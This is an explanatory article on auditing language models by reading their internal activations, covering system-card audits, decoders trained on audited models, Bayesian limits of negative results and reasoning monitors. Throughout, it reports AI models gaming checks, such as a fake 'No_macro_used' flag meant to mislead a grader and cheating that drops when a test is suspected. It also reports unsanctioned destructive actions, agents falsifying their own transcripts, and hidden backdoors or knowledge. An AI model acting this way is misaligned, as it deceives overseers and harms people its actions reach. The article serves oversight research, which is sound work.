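A description of a model's activations is most convincing when it leads to evidence that people can check independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

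This made them suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They searched for such data and found it, so their conclusion no longer depended on the descriptions they had used to decide where to look.

Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a token in the system prompt. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activation at that token.

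Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention odd answers, this is good evidence that the description captured something that affected Claude's choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the team used Claude through its public interface.

When no such check is available, the researchers give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They found that true claims recur more often than false ones. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, as with the earlier deletion test.

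### System cards

Anthropic used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, gives an example. The model had to write a program without macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

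*White-Box Interpretability*, an online digest of the card, notes that the verbalizer may make things up, but that consistent mentions of a concept at several positions counted as solid evidence.

In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This internal reading supported a main finding about the model's character that its actions alone could not have established.

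The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, turned readings into a regular measurement. The details come from a critique by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected this awareness to something the model did:

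| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The critique's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

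Another weakness of the scale is that a high score implies that awareness of the test affected the model's choice, which the judge infers from readings. In Sood's small experiment with autoencoders, descriptions were poor evidence of whether an influence had changed a model's answer. The 43% may therefore include cases in which the model noticed the test but would have acted the same way anyway.

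A test of behaviour measures the effect more directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running a task on which models often cheat, with and without a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a few days of work.

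Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 to be "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. As outside reviewers of an earlier risk report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had also agreed, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk was low. Their main reason, that the models' capabilities were limited, does not depend on activations.

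Anthropic now also uses internal readings to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation drove its decisions.

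### A decoder built on the audited model

Training a decoder on the suspect model itself, an obvious choice for an investigator, worked badly when researchers tried it with copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. The decoder trained on the copy that hid "leaf" was poor at naming "leaf", although it could still name words that other copies were hiding.

The same copy's activations still contained information about the word. An oracle built on the original Qwen model could often name the word from them, and a linear probe could find it inside the oracle that failed to name it. That oracle probably failed because a decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads and inherits its tendency not to say the word. The failing oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an investigator could not have relied on low confidence to detect the failure.

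Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training their oracles only on the original models. An investigator can do the same if an earlier version of the model is available. Anthropic typically builds its autoencoders from early versions of Claude, which may help for the same reason.

An audit can succeed despite this problem. In the game about reward models, the autoencoder helped agents win even though it started as a copy of the audited model. Its verbalizer may have drawn partly on what its own weights had learned from the invented documents. This would normally count against a reading, but here the verbalizer's knowledge came from the audited model, so it still gave the investigator a correct lead.

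More generally, training can make internal readings less dependable.

A second method, which needs no decoder, is therefore useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons, the smallest units of a model's MLP layers, in a fine-tuned model with those in the original. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

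### Why finding nothing does not clear a model

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. An audit would find such a motive 15% of the time, as in the best result above, and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes:

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

The investigator has learned very little. Ten audits that all found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden motive to about 2% if they were independent. But audits that use the same autoencoder at the same layer are not independent, because all ten would miss a motive invisible at that layer.

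An oracle may miss a secret that nobody asks about, and a verbalizer may leave one out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words. A model with a backdoor behaves differently when a certain trigger appears in its input, and it may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

A model that behaves well may still have dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained with "unlearning", which is meant to remove such knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide it instead.

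A negative result would mean more if the investigators first measured how often their tools find hidden motives in the same kind of model. They could plant several known motives in copies of the model, run the full audit on each copy, and use the detection rate in the calculation above. If the tools found 90% of the planted motives, finding nothing would lower the chance of a hidden motive from 10% to about 1%. That figure would be right only if a motive from ordinary training were as easy to find as a planted one.

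### When to read the written reasoning instead

Written reasoning is the better source when a model states its suspicions or plans openly. In a blackmail test like the one described at the start, Claude voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it. The team used the autoencoder to describe only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand, and the sentence voicing suspicion was a small part of the text. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence did not mention a test.

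Monitoring text also takes far fewer resources. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The same incident shows why investigators can't always rely on the text. METR, the evaluation organisation that examined the agents' transcripts, found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small falsifications. Newer models may also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the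 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An auditor can sensibly read the transcript first, then turn to activations if the transcript leaves an action unexplained or there is reason to think the model has concealed something. Reading activations requires access to the model. After the July incident, METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.
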